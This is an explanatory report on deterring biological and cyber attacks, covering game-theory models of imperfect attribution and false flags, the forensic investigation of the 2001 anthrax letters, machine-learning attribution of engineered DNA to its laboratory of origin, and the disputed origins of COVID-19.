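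In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that the defences would work even if the technology were ready. She lists five requirements: rapid detection, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, a drug industry that can respond quickly, coordination between all levels of government, and a cooperative public. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only about a third. She thinks the COVID-19 pandemic showed that the United States did not meet these requirements. During the outbreak of bird flu in American dairy cows, officials said that manufacturers could produce 125 million doses of vaccine within 130 days, which at two doses each would protect fewer than one in five Americans.

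Missile defence is largely up to the government, but defence against disease also depends on state governors and on ordinary people, who may refuse a vaccine. An enemy can exploit that dependence with disinformation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also warns that advertising strong defences could encourage other countries to develop biological weapons. Boasting about visibly weak defences invites an attack, while other governments may mistake impressive ones, especially under military control, for preparations to attack. Russia, for example, has claimed for years that American-funded laboratories in former Soviet states are a cover for weapons work. She would still improve disease detection and response, but through civilian health agencies and for the sake of public health.

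Her alternative, which she calls dissuasion, is to convince governments and terrorists that they would probably never get a working weapon. Handling live agents takes skills that people learn only through long practice. When the Soviet Union asked its Vector laboratory to produce smallpox for weapons, experienced virologists needed five years, even with help from the scientists who had designed the original weapon. Dissuasion can be seen as denial at an earlier stage. If an attacker has a 60% chance of making a weapon that works and a 50% chance of then getting it past the defences, s is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and lowering either figure lowers s.

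Researchers disagree about whether development will stay so difficult. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2024 that language models cannot supply hands-on skill, but the models have improved greatly since then. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) argues that gene editing and computational biology are already bringing formerly state-level capabilities within reach of smaller states, groups and even skilled individuals.

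DiEuliis co-wrote the National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study for the US military that found the country had no comprehensive strategy for deterring biological attacks. The resulting plan has three parts, according to *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework* (Tune, 2026). One part is to prepare for attacks and limit their effects through training and disease surveillance, and another is to keep pathogens and expertise away from potential attackers. Both are forms of denial. The third is to identify those responsible for an attack and hold them to account. At the launch in March 2026, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said that anyone who uses biological weapons must "regret their choice".

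DiEuliis and Giordano think defences are insufficient because no detection system is certain to spot a new agent early, and even the best vaccine takes time to make and distribute, leaving soldiers and civilians exposed in the meantime. In addition to defences, they propose interfering with weapons programmes before an attack, using export controls, sanctions, cyber operations and limits on access to specialised equipment. In the inequality, such measures raise k as well as lowering s. They admit that these measures could hamper useful research or make weapons work more secretive. They also want clear policies on how the United States would respond to an attack.

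The example shows why a defender might want both. If the best available defences only reduce s to 0.4, and k is too small to matter, an attack is worth 40, which is still more than the expected loss of 32. To deter the attack without a harsher penalty or greater resolve, the defender would have to raise the chance of identifying the attacker from 20% to just over 25%.

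## How sure must a defender be about who attacked?

The inequalities so far assume that an attacker is either identified or not. In practice, investigators usually offer a degree of confidence, such as 70%, and a government has to decide whether that is enough to act on. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this decision with cyberattacks in mind, but its reasoning applies to any attack where the attacker's identity is uncertain. One of its main findings is that the strength of the case against one suspect depends on what the other suspects are doing.

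### When retaliation is worth the risk of error

In the model, one defender faces several potential attackers. In each round, at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, not the decision itself. The signal is all the evidence the defender has, such as which servers an intruder used or how the intruder wrote the code. It may be that nothing seems wrong. The defender then chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom.

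The defender can make three kinds of error. It can perceive an attack that never happened (a false alarm), fail to notice a real one (a missed attack), or blame the wrong party (a misidentification).

Baliga and colleagues set the cost of hitting an innocent party at 1. Retaliating against the culprit is worth y to the defender, because it may interrupt the attack, build a reputation or satisfy a desire for revenge. Retaliating against an innocent party is worth y − 1. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worth on average

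β × y + (1 − β) × (y − 1) = y − (1 − β)

The defender therefore retaliates when β reaches 1 − y. If y is 0.4, the defender needs to be only 60% sure, but if y is 0.1, the defender needs to be 90% sure. The threshold also depends on the weapon. If using it in error causes a loss of z instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − y/z. For a very destructive weapon with y at 1 and z at 10, the defender again needs to be 90% sure.

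An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. It attacks when x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. This is the same comparison as in the section on threats, where the chance q of being punished even without attacking weakened a threat, but here q comes from false alarms.

### How one attacker shields another

To work out β, let mᵢ be the chance that suspect i attacks in a given round, and fᵢ the chance that such an attack produces the signal the defender has seen. Let m₀ be the chance that nobody attacks, and f₀ the chance that the signal appears anyway. Then

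βᵢ = mᵢfᵢ / (m₀f₀ + m₁f₁ + … + mₙfₙ)

The denominator adds up all the ways the signal could have arisen, and the numerator is the part that involves suspect i.

Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and no false alarms. Investigators find a clue that appears in 60% of A's attacks and 30% of B's. If both attack equally often, A is guilty with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 2/3. A defender who retaliates when the probability of guilt is at least 0.6 therefore punishes A. But if B attacks three times as often as A, the probability that A is guilty falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 0.4. The defender no longer punishes A, although A's behaviour and the quality of the clue haven't changed. The probability that B is guilty is now 0.6, which is just enough for retaliation, so the defender punishes B even when A carried out the attack and left the clue.

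A escapes as soon as B attacks over a third more often than A does, so B doesn't need to be three times as active.

Since A now risks less, it has more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues show that this holds generally. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they typically attack more. A defender that watches only its worst enemy therefore makes it safer for everyone else to attack. But each extra attack also makes A more suspect, which limits how often it can attack. If B's rate stays the same, the clue is enough to condemn A again once A attacks three quarters as often as B. The attack rates of a hostile state and a milder one therefore end up closer together than you would expect from how much each wants to attack.

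False alarms weaken the case against every suspect. Suppose A and B each attack in 5% of rounds, and the clue also appears in 5% of the rounds in which nobody attacks. When the clue appears, the probability that A attacked is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.015 + 0.045), or 1/3, and the probability that nobody attacked is 1/2.

### When better evidence backfires

Baliga and colleagues found that whether better attribution improves deterrence depends on which errors the defender removes. The first four changes in the table never lead to more attacks, but the last two can.

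| Change | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Helps | Every alarm becomes more convincing |
| Detecting more attacks whose authors are then unmistakable | Helps | Those attackers face punishment, and nobody else becomes less suspect |
| Detecting more attacks of all kinds, with identification unchanged | Helps | It has the same effect on suspicion as reducing false alarms |
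| Missing attacks that would have left only inconclusive evidence | Helps | Those attacks no longer confuse the evidence against others |
| Detecting more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Can backfire | The new cases make existing signals less conclusive |
| Finding surer proof of attacks that already bring retaliation | Can backfire | Weaker evidence loses its force when the surer proof is missing |

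A hypothetical case in the paper shows how detecting more attacks can do harm. Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects, and Iran retaliates when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks. The rest leave a signal that indicates a 76% chance that Israel is the culprit. A different signal appears only after Saudi attacks. Israel then takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half.

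Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. The signal that used to prove Saudi guilt could now also come from an Israeli attack, so Iran stops acting on it and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because there are more Saudi attacks, the probability that Israel is guilty when Iran sees the other signal falls to 62%. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

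More conclusive evidence can do harm even when there is only one suspect. In another of the paper's examples, the United States retaliates against North Korea if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers accompanies 75% of North Korea's attacks, but it also appears in 25% of peaceful rounds. North Korea attacks in a quarter of rounds, so when the United States sees the traffic, it is exactly 50% sure and retaliates.

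American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Traffic without the snippet now implies only a 40% chance that North Korea attacked, because a real attack might well have contained it. If the United States stopped retaliating on traffic alone, North Korea would be punished for only a quarter of its attacks. Attacking would then be worthwhile, because its gain from an attack is a third of its loss from being punished. So North Korea attacks more, until it attacks in a third of rounds and traffic without the snippet implies a 50% chance again. Mistaken retaliation is half as common as before, but attacks are a third more frequent.

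These results require attackers to know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement that the defender keeps secret can only help it.

### False flags and other disguises

A false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work, exploits the suspicion that already falls on others. Baliga and colleagues asked whom an attacker would imitate, assuming for simplicity that only one attacker can imitate others. Other things being equal, the attacker chooses the suspect that is most aggressive and easiest to copy. It also prefers a suspect whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. If a suspect's attacks nearly always leave the same trace, the defender will readily blame that suspect when the trace appears.

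Suppose that A and B attack equally often, but B learns to plant A's clue in 90% of its own attacks. A defender who knows about the trick and finds the clue puts the probability of A's guilt at 0.4, the same as if B had tripled its attacks, so the imitation makes A safer. A defender who doesn't know still puts it at 2/3 and retaliates against A, although B carried out 60% of the attacks with that clue. Baliga and colleagues assume the defender knows how often imitation happens, so their model leaves out the more dangerous case of the unaware defender.

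Imitating another attacker may be getting easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents copy five known hacking groups. In the successful break-ins, 55–80% of the agents' techniques matched the documented habits of the group being copied.

An attacker can also lower suspicion without framing anyone. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, model a government that takes an ineffective public action alongside an effective covert one, so that observers have another explanation for the outcome. They illustrate this with a CIA operation in Guatemala. In the formula, the public action adds to the denominator. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, consider sabotage that the victim mistakes for its own incompetence. The victim may then abandon a project that would otherwise have succeeded. A threat to retaliate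 after detection does little to deter an attacker who aims to go unnoticed in this way.

### Deciding in advance

The discussion so far has assumed that the defender retaliates only when it seems worthwhile after the attack. A government can also try to bind itself to a retaliation policy beforehand, for example with a military doctrine that penalises commanders who depart from it. Baliga and colleagues show that the best such policy never leads any attacker to attack more often and usually makes attacks rarer, though it does not mean retaliating harder every time.

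The defender should direct the extra threats at adversaries whose decisions they would change. Suppose one adversary gains 0.9 from an attack and another gains 0.3, and attacking currently raises either one's chance of punishment by 25 percentage points. Both attack, but if the defender raises the figure to 35 points for each, the second stops and the first still attacks. The best target for additional threats is therefore the most deterrable adversary, meaning one that is close to holding back or whose attacks are easy to attribute, and this may not be the most aggressive one. For this reason, Baliga and colleagues question the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy, which concentrated on China and Russia.

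The best policy may also include not retaliating when the evidence is ambiguous. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of weak alarms are false. In the paper's example, an ambiguous signal is equally likely with or without an attack, while a strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one. If the defender can't commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker takes every opportunity to attack. A defender that can commit retaliates three times in four after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one, and the attacker then takes only half of its opportunities.

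Without commitment, attacks happen in half of all rounds, so the defender is still 50% sure of an attack after the ambiguous signal and sometimes retaliates. Retaliating then does not deter attacks, because the signal is equally likely whether or not the attacker attacks. Attacking raises the chance of punishment by only about 17 percentage points without commitment, compared with 25 under the committed policy. The 25-point increase is just enough to deter the attacker from taking its less tempting opportunities, because its gain from them is a quarter of the harm it would suffer from punishment. Under the committed policy, the defender also retaliates against an innocent party in one peaceful round in eight instead of one in four. Wolitzky told MIT News that a blind commitment to retaliate after every attack would raise the risk of responding to false alarms.

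Sometimes the defender should also give up a weapon in advance. Suppose it is 70% sure of a suspect's guilt. Its usual weapon, with y at 0.4 and z at 1, is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A milder weapon, with y at 0.3 and z at 0.4, is worth 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.18, so the defender will choose it. Having that option may weaken deterrence if the milder weapon hardly hurts the attacker. Adding a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence in the model, but Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out dangers such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal. The stronger weapon has no effect if the evidence never becomes good enough to justify using it.

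An alliance can commit itself through its voting rules. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, considers four countries that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. Suppose each would vote to retaliate after 75% of real attacks and 10% of false ones. If two votes are enough, the alliance retaliates after 95% of real attacks and 5% of false ones. If it requires unanimity, which is NATO's rule for shared policies, it almost never retaliates by mistake, but it retaliates after only 32% of real attacks.

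Across 13 invented settings, requiring two votes out of four gave the best balance on average, with retaliation after about 92% of real attacks and 12% of false ones. The calculation treats the votes as independent, but allies who share intelligence would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real advantage of voting is probably smaller.

### Claims of strength

Baliga and colleagues left open what would happen if a defender could advertise its ability to hit back. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took up this question in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*. A cyber weapon often relies on a software flaw that the enemy has not noticed, so demonstrating the weapon may make it useless. A government can therefore only claim to have one, which it could do just as easily if it had none.

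In the working version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), the defender knows whether it is strong or weak. It makes its claim, the attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate. Complete honesty is impossible because some defenders would gain by lying if attackers believed every claim. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds a similar problem with signals that cost money. In some cases, a weak defender gains by paying to imitate a strong one, unless it has committed itself in advance.

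A defender can reduce the chance of an attack by being partly honest about its strength. In one numerical example, a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one does so about 44% of the time. The chance of an attack is then 71.5%, compared with 77.2% in an equilibrium where the claims carry no information. The improvement comes from the admissions of weakness. The paper's formulas give an attack rate of about 87% after a claim of strength, but only about 41% after an admission of weakness. A defender that has claimed strength always retaliates, whatever the evidence, so the attacker gains no safety by holding back. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only when the evidence suggests an attack, so holding back makes retaliation less likely.

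With other numbers, the defender is slightly better off when attacks are more likely. The chance of an attack rises from 26.0% to 72.9%, but the defender's average loss falls from 0.260 to 0.249, on a scale where an attack without retaliation is a loss of 1. Retaliation is less often mistaken when attacks are common, and more of the attacks come when the defender is strong. This "anti-deterrence" depends on assuming that a strong defender recovers 90% of its loss by retaliating. That might be reasonable if retaliation stops a computer intrusion halfway, but no retaliation would recover 90% of the losses from a pandemic.

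Welburn and colleagues also found no equilibrium in which the attacker never attacks. If nobody ever attacked, every alarm would be false, so the defender would have no reason to retaliate and attacking would be safe.

### What the models leave out

Both models assume that the players know how often each suspect attacks and how often each kind of attack leaves a given clue. Governments can estimate these figures for cyberattacks because they are frequent. For attacks that have hardly ever happened, such as the deliberate release of a pandemic virus, the attack rates are guesses. Doubling a guess about one suspect changes β as much as doubling the strength of the forensic evidence.

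In models of this kind, the defender also has a complete list of suspects. Dam (2026) points this out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* and studies what changes when somebody unseen may also act. In the example with A and B attacking equally often, suppose an unnoticed third group attacks as often as A and leaves the same clue just as frequently. The true probability that A is guilty is then 0.4, but the defender believes it is 2/3 and retaliates.

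Real governments may not weigh evidence this calmly. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, argue that anger after an unclaimed attack makes people feel certain and want someone to blame, even when the evidence is weak. An experiment in which participants read about a fictional terrorist attack gave their argument some support. Anger makes a defender more likely to retaliate but also more likely to punish the innocent, so it could strengthen or weaken deterrence.

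The attackers in the 2020 model do not care what happens to one another and use false flags only to avoid blame. But Baliga told Kellogg Insight (*How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, 2018) that someone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to make a hack look Chinese. That attacker wants the defender to retaliate against the wrong country, so a defender that promises to retaliate readily makes the attack more attractive.

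Above all, Baliga and colleagues assume that retaliation is credible once the defender knows the culprit. They build this in by never letting y fall below zero, so that they can study attribution on its own. Other work suggests that the assumption often fails. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* describes a model in which a victim may keep quiet about a hack if the attacker is hard to hurt and the public is not very angry, partly to avoid revealing its own technical abilities.

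The problem is worse if the culprit has nuclear weapons or could release another pathogen, because retaliating against the right party might then do the defender more harm than good. If y is −0.2, the threshold for retaliation is 1.2. No probability can be that high, so even a full confession would not lead the defender to retaliate.

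## How well can a biological attack be traced?

To hold anyone responsible for a biological attack, a government has to know whether the outbreak was deliberate, whether the organism was engineered, which laboratory it came from and who released it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, because an engineered virus could escape by accident and an attacker could use a natural strain from a laboratory freezer.

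Doubts about each step of an attribution add up. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that an outbreak was deliberate, 90% sure of the laboratory if it was, and 90% sure of the culprit if they have the right laboratory. Their confidence in the whole accusation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, that is enough for a defender who retaliates at 60% confidence, but not for one who waits for 90%.

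### What evidence answers each question

Investigators judge whether an outbreak is deliberate mainly through epidemiology, the study of who fell ill, where and when. Several cases in one office, or a strain that doesn't occur in the area, are grounds for suspicion. But doctors usually look for an ordinary explanation first, and a government may encourage them to, as the Soviet Union did after anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Sometimes the decisive evidence comes from an insider rather than from medicine. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella*. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, note that scientists matched the strain to a tube in the cult's secret laboratory only after an insider had pointed to the group.

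Scientists check whether an organism was engineered by searching its genome for foreign genes or for the seams that some construction methods leave. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics*, published in December 2025, most detection programs for pathogens specialise in one kind of change, such as large insertions, and struggle with others. Some engineering leaves no detectable trace. The search is harder still in waste water or soil. *Synsor* explains that analysts may have to search the genetic material of everything in such a sample without knowing what they are looking for.

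False alarms are also a problem because engineered outbreaks are rare. Suppose that one outbreak in 1,000 involves an engineered organism, and that a test flags 99% of engineered organisms and 1% of natural ones. Only about 9% of the flagged outbreaks would involve an engineered organism.

Scientists can look for the source laboratory by comparing the organism with the stocks that laboratories keep or, if somebody engineered it, by looking for design habits typical of a particular laboratory. Neither method shows who released it. Nielsen and Voigt point out that finding a Duracell battery in a bomb does not make a Duracell employee the bomber. The cult's *Salmonella* came from a commercial supplier, which gave investigators a lead but did not make the supplier a suspect. To identify the person responsible, investigators need access records, witnesses, emails and other ordinary police evidence.

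### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that at least 22 people fell ill, five of whom died, and that another 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. The notes in the letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Allah is great". If the FBI's eventual conclusion is right, these were a false flag meant to implicate an Islamist group.

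Nobody realised for weeks that there had been an attack. Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints. Investigators had no reason to suspect terrorism until early October, when a Florida hospital diagnosed inhaled anthrax in two employees of the same media company.

Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which had been found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The spores had therefore almost certainly come from a laboratory, and the FBI found only 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad that held the strain. That still left many suspects, and the FBI investigated more than 400 people in depth.

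Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became publicly known as a "person of interest" in the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters in August 2002. His work had given him access to the Ames strain used in the letters, his training slides described an anthrax attack by letter, and he had refilled a prescription for an anthrax antibiotic two days before each mailing. All of this had innocent explanations. He had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people in biodefence often used such scenarios for training. The Justice Department eventually cleared him, mainly because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask to which it traced the spores.

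The search for that flask began when a technician grew spores from the letters for an extended period and saw a few colonies with unusual colours and textures. Scientists found mutations that caused these differences and developed tests for four of them. Meanwhile, the FBI collected 1,070 samples of the Ames strain from the laboratories that held it. By early 2007, only eight samples had tested positive for all four mutations, and records showed that all eight came from a single flask, labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at Fort Detrick, had created it in 1997.

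Other people had access to the flask, and Ivins had sent some of its contents to two other laboratories, so investigators went back to ordinary detective work and ruled out everyone else. They also found that Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him and he could not explain. Post offices in his area had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone, but no court tested the evidence.

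### What the anthrax science could not settle

The FBI asked the US National Research Council to review its scientific work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had engineered it, but concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another stock.

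If flask RMR-1029 was the source of the spores in the letters, somebody had first used a little of its contents to grow more. The committee thought this could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. The Justice Department had judged the culprit's skill to be considerable, but the committee saw no scientific basis for estimating it. The committee did not review the police evidence and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

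*Comparison of the Material in the Letters with Samples*, a chapter of the same National Academies review, explains why nobody can turn eight matches in over a thousand samples into a reliable probability. The samples were not independent, because all the laboratories' stocks descended from the one at Fort Detrick and laboratories had passed them around for years. The eight matches all trace back to one flask, so they count more like one match than eight. The collection was probably incomplete too, since one of the three foreign laboratories sent nothing and some stocks may no longer have existed. Laboratories prepared their own samples from rather vague instructions, so the FBI relied partly on the people it was investigating. One of the samples that Ivins submitted was disputed.

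GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, criticised the FBI for not measuring the uncertainty in its results. The report added that scientists still did not know enough about how bacteria mutate in laboratories to say what a genetic match between samples means. In 2007, an FBI team had recommended experiments to check whether the mutations were unique to Ivins's flask, but PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reports that nobody carried them out.

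One of the genetic tests had a false negative rate of 43%, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. Such a test will often miss a mutation and so may wrongly clear a stock. With two independent tests of each stock, the chance of missing the mutation both times would have been 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%. Laboratories had sent two samples of each stock, but the FBI tested only one and stored the other.

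These doubts arose even though the FBI was working in unusually good conditions. The strain was rare, and nearly all the laboratories that held it were American, so investigators could subpoena samples and search offices. The investigation still took seven years and 600,000 hours of work. Someone planning an attack from abroad could expect investigators to have much less evidence to work with, and a threat of swift retaliation would be hard to believe if identifying the culprit took that long.

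### Recognising a laboratory by its designs

Engineered DNA offers a kind of evidence that was missing from the anthrax. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in many ways, and their choice of genes, control sequences and assembly methods reflects their training and habits. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls this combination of choices a "methodological signature". Nielsen and Voigt compare it to the odd spellings and hyphens that identified Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". None was unique to him, but together they linked his manifesto to his earlier letters.

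To teach computers to recognise these signatures, researchers have mostly used plasmids, small rings of DNA that engineers use to carry genes into cells. Laboratories deposit them with Addgene, a non-profit repository that records who sent each one. Researchers train a program on some of the plasmids, then test whether it can identify which laboratory each of the others came from.

Nielsen and Voigt used a neural network to predict which laboratory a plasmid came from. Its 128 filters, each 12 DNA letters wide, slide along the sequence to detect patterns, and the network combines the strongest response from each filter into a probability for every laboratory. It picked the right laboratory out of 827 in 48% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess. When they hid short stretches of DNA to see which ones mattered, they found that most plasmids had no single stretch that identified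 the laboratory.

Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, raised the figure to 70% with a larger collection. Their program merges DNA letters that often occur together into longer units, then reads these units in order. It also uses six simple traits, such as the temperature at which the host bacteria grow. Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, reached 76% without machine learning by matching fragments of DNA.

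Between August and October 2020, 299 teams competed in the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, a public contest that used the same data as Alley and colleagues. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team was right 81.9% of the time, and that averaging the predictions of the four prizewinners was slightly more accurate.

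| Model | Categories | First choice correct | Correct answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt (2018) | 827 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues (2020) | 1,314 | 70% | 85% |
| Contest winner (2020) | 1,314 | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 1,314 | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The 1,314 categories are 1,313 individual laboratories and one group for all those with fewer than ten plasmids. That group covers about 2,400 of the 3,751 laboratories in the collection, so the models could not identify most laboratories individually. Small collections may still be useful, though. In *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, Camargo, Soares and Marques (2021) ranked the right laboratory in the top ten 76% of the time with a tenth of the sequences.

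A model that cannot identify the responsible laboratory may still help rule out innocent ones, which reduces the risk of misidentification. Crook and colleagues therefore asked how long a list of suspects must be to almost certainly include the right laboratory. With the winning model, a list of 11 laboratories included the right one 95% of the time, but reaching 99% took a list of 299. With the combined model, a list of 177 was enough to reach 99%.

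A defender deciding whether to retaliate also needs to know whether attributions reported with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Alley and colleagues adjusted their model until its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average. For three of the four prizewinners in the contest, the average gap was 23.5 points, so attributions reported with 80% confidence could be correct less than 60% of the time. The contest scored teams on how well they ranked laboratories, which gave them no reason to make their probabilities accurate. Alley and colleagues warned that 70% accuracy is not conclusive, and that investigators with such tools should still rely almost entirely on human expertise.

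### Why plasmids are a poor guide to pathogens

The contest was much easier than a real investigation. Everyone knew in advance that the plasmids were engineered, and the sequences came from a well-kept database. After an attack, investigators may have a damaged sample or only part of a genome, and somebody may be trying to mislead them.

A pathogen's DNA also differs from a plasmid's. A typical plasmid is a few thousand letters long and consists largely of parts that somebody chose, whereas most of a pathogen's genome evolved. A coronavirus has about 30,000 letters and an anthrax bacterium more than five million, and an engineer might have changed only a few of them. A program that has learned which standard parts each laboratory tends to use in its plasmids will find few of those parts in such a genome.

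Training attribution systems on the genomes of engineered pathogens would help, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says that too few of these genomes are public. It suggests starting with viral vectors, which are disabled viruses that researchers use to deliver genes. Addgene has just over 1,000 of these vectors, and the article estimates that a good system would need ten to a hundred times as many.

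More data of this kind would still leave out the most important suspects. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from Addgene, and a covert weapons programme has no reason to contribute. If a model is right 82% of the time when the true source is on its list, and there is a 50% chance that the source is on the list, the model's first choice is right 41% of the time. In many of the other cases, its first choice would be an innocent laboratory. This is the danger of an unseen suspect that Dam described.

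Governments could build a restricted collection from high-security laboratories, but it would be dangerous if it leaked. For secret laboratories, the article proposes identifying the country instead, on the theory that scientists in the same region share methods. Alley and colleagues found some support for this. When American plasmids were excluded, their program picked the right country out of 33 about 76% of the time, but it did worse for countries with few plasmids in their data. This result doesn't establish whether a secret military laboratory uses the same methods as nearby universities.

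Even a correct attribution may not persuade anyone if nobody can explain it. According to the article, a program might identify a laboratory from a piece of DNA that looks distinctive but is a common contaminant. PlasmidHawk partly avoids this problem because it shows which DNA fragments led to its answer, so other scientists can check them.

Newer work uses messier data. In March 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a contest to tell natural, accidental and deliberate events apart. According to Rice University's *Rice computer scientists race ahead in pathogen-detection DARPA challenge*, teams first had to find known pathogens in a complex sample, then detect suspicious events and trace their origin. In the final round they had 24 hours to process 600 to 800 terabytes of data, according to DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed,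 scale* (2026). A DARPA official said the best methods were orders of magnitude better than current tools. But the scenarios were simulated, and the announcement gives the teams' rankings without their accuracy rates, so their results are hard to compare with the plasmid results.

Another approach is to mark DNA when a computer designs it. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) describes adding a hidden statistical pattern to the output of two AI models that generate DNA sequences. A detector found the pattern in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model. The mark could show which model generated a sequence but not who used the model, and it works only if the model's developer has added it.

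### COVID-19 and the missing samples

Officials have been unable to agree even on whether COVID-19 first reached people naturally from an infected animal or through an accident connected with research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. Few suspect an attack. In a declassified report of June 2023, all the US intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all agreed that nobody had genetically engineered it.

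In that report, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural one. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. Intelligence agencies use the label "low confidence" when their evidence is thin or fragmentary. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization found that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but said that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without more information.

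Much of the missing information was in China. The WHO had asked for genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and records of work and safety at the city's laboratories, but China had not supplied them. Other evidence is probably gone for good. Many of the first known patients had worked or shopped at the Huanan market, which the authorities closed on 1 January 2020. Scientists swabbed its surfaces, but nobody tested the live wild mammals that traders had been selling there, and better software cannot make up for those missing samples.

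Politics has made the remaining evidence harder to use. In April 2025 the White House turned the government's COVID-19 website into a page arguing that the virus leaked from a laboratory. The same month, the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have started in the United States. A finding from either government would now convince few people except those who already distrust the other.

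A country under biological attack could take samples from its own patients from the first day. But to match those samples to a source, as the FBI tried to do with RMR-1029, it would also need samples from the suspect's laboratories. The FBI could get them with a subpoena, which wouldn't work against a foreign state.

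## Who can officially establish who used a chemical or biological weapon?

An accusation against a state carries more weight if it comes from international investigators than from the state's rivals. But these investigators depend on governments to start an investigation and let them in.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is the main body for chemical weapons, and it enforces a treaty that took effect in 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but no organisation enforces it.

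| Mechanism | Who starts it | Access | Can it name a culprit? | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | The Secretary-General, after a report from any UN member | Needs the host government's consent | Its 2013 mission to Syria could not | A host that refuses or delays entry |
| Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention | The Security Council, after a complaint from a member of the convention | Members have promised to cooperate | Only if the Council asks for it | A veto |
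| Joint UN and OPCW investigation in Syria, 2015–2017 | The Security Council | Syria had a duty to cooperate | Yes | A veto on renewal |
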